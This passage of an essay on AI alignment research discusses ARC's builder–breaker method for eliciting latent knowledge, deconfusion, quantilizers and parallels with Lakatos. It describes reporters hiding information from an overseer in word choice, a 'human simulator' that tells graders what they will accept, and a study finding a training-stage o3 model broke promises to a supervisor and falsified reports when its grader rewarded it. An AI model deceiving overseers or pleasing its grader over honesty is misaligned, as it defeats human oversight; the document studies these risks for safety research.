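The judging also shows that ARC paid some attention to how much a counterexample had to assume. The most common winning idea was to reward a reporter for giving answers that help a second AI with some task. ARC objected that a reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words, and gave only honourable mentions to proposals vulnerable to this counterexample. Other entrants had found ways to block such hidden messages. To break their proposals, ARC had to suppose that a reporter could efficiently encode information in the details of a false but believable story. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded those entrants prizes.

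The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then moved from inventing penalties towards explaining what happens inside neural networks. Its next major problem was how to formalise the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise, a problem it described as central to its approach to ELK. By 2026 it was trying to estimate a network's behaviour from its internal weights, without assuming that untested inputs will behave like tested ones. For one simple type of network with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that usually estimates the average output more efficiently than running the network on samples, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026).

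This work has not yet produced a solution to ELK. One hope is to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, as a video of a safe diamond would after tampering. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that this project is mostly on hold and that nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture. It also treats the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a technical problem that ARC has yet to tackle. This difference is very close to the one between a direct translator and a human simulator.

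Christiano has since returned to ARC as executive director. In *returning to arc* (2026), he estimated that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. His 50% estimate in 2021 was the chance that a worst-case solution exists, whether or not ARC finds it in time, so the lower figure doesn't show that he has become more doubtful that there is one.

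### Practice for researchers, and an objection to it

Builder–breaker has also become a training exercise. ARC ran its contest partly to help people learn the method. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), Abram Demski told readers to try it on a plan for avoiding catastrophe from AI altogether. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen recommended doing it five or ten times as much as one otherwise would. Benson-Tilsen advised newcomers to break five proposals, do something else for a while, then devise one or two more and break those, along with some from the literature. They should start with complete proposals, Benson-Tilsen argued, because people who work only on components do not learn to spot "shell games", in which a plan appears to solve a problem but only moves it somewhere else. The advice draws on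 about a decade of work on the problem, but Benson-Tilsen explicitly offered it without evidence, and nobody seems to have tested whether the exercise produces better researchers.

In the comments on Demski's post, the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that the method could produce worse research. He thought it encourages people to design around one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". His example was a network trained on ordinary data and then, by reinforcement learning, rewarded for approaching a diamond. A breaker may object that the network could learn to pursue the reward itself. In Turner's experience, people then conclude that simple reinforcement learning cannot work. He wanted them to ask under what conditions the network would learn to pursue the reward, and thought that experiments could already help answer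 this.

Demski replied that the builder may answer with probabilities. If a plan needs at least one of several coins to land heads, the breaker can point out that they might all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of this is about one in a thousand, which may be too high if failure means catastrophe. With billions of coins, the chance is small enough for the builder to ignore. Demski also said that if a counterexample exposes a testable assumption, the builder can respond by testing it. But he admitted to a bias against this move because he did not see how to draw confident conclusions about highly capable future systems from present ones.

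Turner accepted that he had been criticising the method as he remembered people practising it, not as Demski described it. Demski's reply is a weaker defence of ARC's original version, in which a test case counts however improbable it is. Christiano's best defence of that version is that the worst-case problem may be easier to work on, together with his advice to run experiments in parallel instead of waiting for theory.

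The two still disagreed about how networks learn. Demski suspected that a large enough network would already contain some part that models the training process, and that rewards could then strengthen this part. Turner expected early training to strengthen simpler responses instead. This is an empirical question, so experiments are more likely to settle it than further rounds of the game.

### Do models learn to please their grader?

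Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a related worry in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, that training teaches models to please their grader, the process that scores their work. Such a model is hard to recognise for much the same reason as a human simulator. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model behaves like one that does what they intend.

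The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and textbooks and trained two copies of the same model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If both copies lean towards the style that their grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test. They described both the grader's and users' preferences because, in earlier trials with only one party, models had inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

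They applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its behaviour changed much less when the documents described conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law.

A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed this. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

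| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It mostly stopped once it believed that its grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described a leadership that preferred it to finish the task. A second test, in which the model had a reason to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

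Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat. On one measure of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

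Breakers therefore have some evidence that the danger of a model trying to please the grader is not just speculative. The results are less decisive about Turner's example, which concerned the first motives to form when a network starts receiving rewards. The early version of o3 depended much less on its beliefs about the grader, which is compatible with Turner's view, but it had already been through some reinforcement learning. The evidence that this dependence increased during training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks. The researchers also could not be sure that the grader in their documents matched whatever concept of a grader the model had, or that the extra training had changed nothing else.

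Højmark and colleagues could easily check whether a model had kept its promise, but ELK concerns questions whose answers people cannot check, so it remains open as well. If people grade a reporter's answers, a reporter that gives the answers they will grade highly will behave like a human simulator. But the researchers did not train any reporters, so they could not find out whether training would produce a human simulator or a direct translator.

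## Deconfusion and the comparison with Lakatos: what carries over and what does not

Christiano and colleagues considered only clear-cut cases so that they did not have to define knowledge. Other alignment researchers work on such definitions directly and call this work *deconfusion*.

### What deconfusion is

The forum page *Deconfusion* takes its definition from a 2018 research update by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its work on alignment theory. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, described deconfusion as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". One of his examples was infinity. A child who hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity may subtract infinity from both sides and get 8 = 0. Soares thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in much the same way. Students today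 can avoid the mistake by learning the coherent concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out.

Soares also counted Cauchy's overhaul of analysis as deconfusion. Lakatos's second case study, on continuous functions, comes from that overhaul.

In 2021 Adam Shimi, who described himself as a full-time deconfusion researcher, added that people always deconfuse a concept for some application, even if only curiosity. He saw the aim as explaining a confusing idea in terms of better-understood ones and finding the version of it that helps with the application, without having to find the concept's essence.

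Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* offers a way to choose which concepts to work on. A researcher plays both builder and breaker on the whole problem of avoiding an AI catastrophe until a vague but plausible plan survives. The researcher then asks which terms in the plan need a stricter definition before anyone can judge it properly. Demski expects the same few to keep coming up, such as "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs". Trying to define one of them may expose others that are just as unclear.

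In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski also describes an "early game" in which both plans and objections are informal. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection, that is a good sign, because a breaker who could show that the whole idea was hopeless should have done so. The builder then has to make the plan more precise, and the game moves towards a formal "late game". Lakatos's class follows a similar course. The pupils do not need to define a simply-connected face until the crested cube shows them which step of the proof depends on this property.

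### Who cites Lakatos

This resemblance is not evidence that Lakatos influenced anyone. Demski's post doesn't mention him, nor does Benson-Tilsen's advice to researchers or the main text of the section where Christiano and colleagues explain their rules. Searches pairing Lakatos's name with AI alignment turn up no alignment researcher who cites *Proofs and Refutations*, though they could easily miss a footnote or a comment.

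Demski calls the builder–breaker method, to an extent, "just the ordinary philosophical method", especially that of analytic philosophy, and a common pattern in other fields. If so, alignment researchers could have arrived at it without reading Lakatos.

Researchers outside alignment have modelled Lakatos's classroom dialogue as something very like builder–breaker. *Trial and error mathematics* (2018) describes a computer model that treats the dialogue as a formal game between a Proponent and an Opponent, with moves that include raising counterexamples and monster-barring. However, the model represents arguments about mathematics, not about training AI systems.

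### The human simulator as a monster

As an illustration, which is not ARC's own, consider the claim that a reporter trained on answers people can check will tell the truth. A builder might argue for it as follows:

1. The predictor represents what has really happened in the vault.
2. People label the training questions correctly.
3. A reporter that answers from the predictor's representation will match those labels.
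4. Training will therefore produce such a reporter, and it will go on telling the truth when people can no longer check.

The human simulator, which answers as a human observer would, also matches the labels, so step 4 does not follow. Each of the five responses in Lakatos's dialogue has a counterpart here.

Someone who *surrenders* drops the training strategy and the whole argument for it, including step 1, which the human simulator does not affect and which is the main reason to think ELK has a solution. *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (Shimi, 2022) gives a more general reason for patience. Shimi would not bet on any current alignment proposal, but points out that research often advances by building on unpromising ideas. Copernicus's astronomy, for example, at first predicted observations less accurately than Ptolemy's.

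A *monster-barrer* replies that a human simulator is not a reporter, because a reporter by definition reports what the model knows. This definition protects the claim from the counterexample, but the training process is unchanged and may still produce a human simulator.

*Monster-adjustment* reinterprets the answers. One could take the human simulator's answer that the diamond is safe to mean that an observer would believe it is safe, which is true. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) describes both monster-barring and monster-adjustment as ways of exploiting vague definitions, here the definitions of "reporter" and "truth". Neither method helps anyone find out where the diamond is.

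*Exception-barring* limits the claim to questions that people can check. The limited claim is much safer, and a developer could use a reporter that satisfies it to save people from checking. But the restriction leaves out the whole problem, because ELK concerns the questions that people can't check.

*Lemma-incorporation* turns the faulty step of a proof into a condition of the theorem. Here the theorem becomes that the reporter will answer truthfully if training favours direct translators, which answer from the model's latent knowledge, over all other reporters that match the labels. This is correct but nearly empty, because nobody knows how to tell whether a training process meets the condition. The builder needs a more basic condition that implies it. One can read ARC's later strategies, which include better labels and penalties, as attempts to supply one. They all met counterexamples,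 but they helped ARC isolate ontology identification, the problem of matching the model's concepts to people's. Ontology identification is the nearest thing in ELK to a proof-generated concept, although it names something that an unfinished proof still lacks.

The human simulator is certainly a local counterexample, because it breaks step 4, but it is less clear whether it also refutes the claim. Training might happen to favour direct translators anyway, in which case the claim would be true even though the argument for it is bad. Under ARC's worst-case rule, however, the builder has to show that the strategy cannot fail, and the human simulator refutes that stronger claim.

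Demski warns that outsiders often miss this distinction. They read about *wireheading*, in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal, and conclude that alignment researchers confidently predict it. Demski claims only that rewards cannot rule it out, just as labels cannot rule out a human simulator.

### A definition that fits its guarantee

Demski's example of deconfusion done well is the *quantilizer*, an AI design that optimises only up to a point. It starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the actions a careful person might take, and ranks them by an imperfect score. It then picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution, keeping the actions' relative probabilities, whereas a maximiser would take the action with the highest score.

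Let P(a) be the probability of an action in the trusted distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q. If c(a) is the cost of an action and is never negative, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose a catastrophe has a harm of 1, everything else has a harm of 0, and one in a million trusted actions is catastrophic. With q = 1/100, the quantilizer's chance of catastrophe is at most one in ten thousand, even if every catastrophic action is in the top hundredth. With q at one in a million, the bound rises to 1, so it guarantees nothing.

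The definition contains little beyond what this proof needs. Choosing at random within the top fraction keeps any one bad action from becoming too likely, and q gives an exact meaning to "too much optimization". The proof works for any cost that is never negative, so nobody has to define "catastrophe" in detail. Demski values this because every extra assumption is another chance to be wrong.

The bound still assumes that the trusted distribution is as safe as people think, and that an action is no more dangerous when an AI takes it than when a person does. It also applies only to a single choice. Over ten thousand choices, each with the maximum allowed risk of one in ten thousand, the expected number of catastrophes would be one.

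### True names and premature definitions

John Wentworth asks for more in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He wants alignment researchers to find the "true names" of concepts such as goals and optimisation, meaning mathematical formulations that still work when something optimises hard against them. Most measures fail this test. In Wentworth's story, planners reward a Soviet factory for the number of nails it makes and get tiny, useless ones, then reward total weight instead and get nails like lumps of steel.

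In his example of success, a device leaks a radio signal. The designers first ensure that the leaked signal is uncorrelated with the signals inside, but an adversary still recovers some information with more advanced statistics. For example, suppose the internal signal x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks x². The correlation is zero, yet a leaked 0 reveals that x is 0. The two signals share about 0.92 bits of *mutual information*, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. If the designers make the mutual information zero, the leaked signal reveals nothing about the internal signal, however clever the adversary is.

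The adversary's success is a counterexample to the idea that zero correlation means no leak, and a proof of secrecy needs the stronger condition of zero mutual information. So far, Wentworth's example fits Lakatos well. But Wentworth also expects to find the same true name behind many different instances of a concept, whereas in Lakatos's history different proofs of Euler's formula led to different concepts of "polyhedron". That history gives some reason to expect several useful definitions of "agent" or "knowledge", each suited to a particular argument. Mutual information is useful for far more than radio leaks, though, so a single definition can sometimes serve many purposes.

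Demski thinks the search for true names "sounds like magic" and is too restrictive. It would exclude the quantilizer, whose guarantee disappears when q is too small. He would settle for descriptions robust enough to support a plan, including a description of where the plan stops working.

Shimi worries that a researcher may rush to a mathematical definition, become attached to it and study its properties without checking that it still fits the original idea. Shimi admitted doing this with a definition of goal-directedness, and recommended Wentworth's remedy of formalising a concept for one application at a time and trying to unify the results later. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), Wentworth also says that some researchers make the opposite mistake of never committing to a precise definition, and so miss most of the benefit.

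Delta's definitions of "polyhedron" show that precision is not enough. Most were exact, but he chose them to exclude particular solids and never asked what the proof required. According to *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013), Lakatos thought that mathematicians justified definitions in other ways only because they did not know about proof-generated ones. The paper argues that his account is too limited. This seems right for deconfusion, where a definition that fits a proof perfectly can still fail the application, for instance if no real AI system satisfies it.

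### Where the comparison is weaker

Anyone can check the picture frame counterexample by counting its corners, edges and faces, but a breaker often has only a story about a machine that nobody has built. Christiano and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing a vague counterexample to an informal proof, which mathematicians accept because they expect to be able to fill in the details. If every attempt to make a vague counterexample precise failed, Christiano and colleagues would take this as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

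Even an exact counterexample can fail to address the intended claim. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which examines language models' answers to randomly chosen mathematical conjectures, reports that some of the counterexamples were extremely simple, such as five points joined in a ring. The researchers suspected that the models had misread the conjectures' intended meaning. Still, mathematicians can agree that such an object contradicts a conjecture as written, whereas a builder and a breaker may never agree that a story is possible.

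The comparison is also strained because Lakatos presents Cauchy's proof before any counterexamples, and the pupils learn from each counterexample by finding the step it breaks. Builders often have no proof. One commenter on Demski's post doubted that anyone had yet divided alignment into even two sub-problems that people could work on separately, whereas Cauchy's thought experiment divided Euler's conjecture into three lemmas. But the Teacher was unsure of all three lemmas, so a builder does not need a finished proof. A rough argument with its assumptions stated, which Demski asks for, is enough for a breaker to find the faulty step. If the builder offers a proposal with no argument for it, people may learn little from a counterexample that defeats it.

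A more serious difference is that cases excluded from an alignment guarantee can still cause harm. Once the Teacher has restricted Euler's formula to simple polyhedra, the picture frame is no longer a counterexample. A guarantee about the vault might similarly exclude tampering that no person could understand, but the AI guarding the diamond could still tamper in that way, and its search for actions with good-looking results might even lead it to do so. Developers could respond by restricting the system as well as the claim, for example by using a quantilizer, which chooses only from trusted actions.

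Alignment researchers could also look for several safety arguments that rely on different sets of assumptions. Demski suggests counting how many assumptions can fail before no safety argument is left. With three assumptions and three arguments, each using a different pair, any one assumption can fail and one argument will still hold. This helps only if the arguments are good and the assumptions do not all fail together. Demski thinks that alignment researchers do not yet have even one good argument.

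Corfield thinks mathematicians may also rightly change their minds about which problems and properties are central. The study of polyhedra, for example, became much richer when it turned into a study of stretchable surfaces. An alignment researcher who set out to make a reporter truthful and ended with a theorem about something else would have helped mathematics but not the owner of the diamond. The theorem may still prove useful later, and Shimi's broad idea of an application allows for that. But someone has to check whether the new concept solves the original problem, which Lakatos's pupils never had to do.

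Mathematicians took 26 years to repair Cauchy's theorem on continuous functions, and the error endangered nobody in the meantime. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works for human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. Benson-Tilsen considers ordinary science too slow for alignment and advises researchers to generalise boldly from each failure. For example, they might propose that any workable plan must have a certain feature, then try to refute that claim as well. This could save some time, especially if Lakatos was right that repairing Cauchy's theorem took so long because mathematicians did not reread the proof. It would not make errors less harmful, because a breaker can miss a counterexample that turns up only after deployment.

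Finally, alignment researchers can sometimes run an experiment. Alex Altair argues in *Agent foundations* that experiments would not help with the mathematical study of agents, because the most powerful agents do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to test, and because researchers already have enough information but do not understand it. Altair's model is Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936, probably without needing experiments.

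One commenter on the post objects that only observation can show whether a mathematical theory describes anything real, and adds that humans and current AI models are both available to study. The commenter also suspects that computation was unusually easy to formalise. Another commenter replies that some of the most important ideas in physics, including Einstein's on simultaneity, came from thought experiments. The first answers that those ideas became successful theories only because people later tested them.

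The objection is strongest when a dispute concerns what training does. The tests on OpenAI's o3 showed that the model increasingly sided with its grader, which Turner and Demski could not have established by argument. Such tests can show which of a breaker's stories already happen, though not that a training strategy is safe in every possible case, as ARC wanted.
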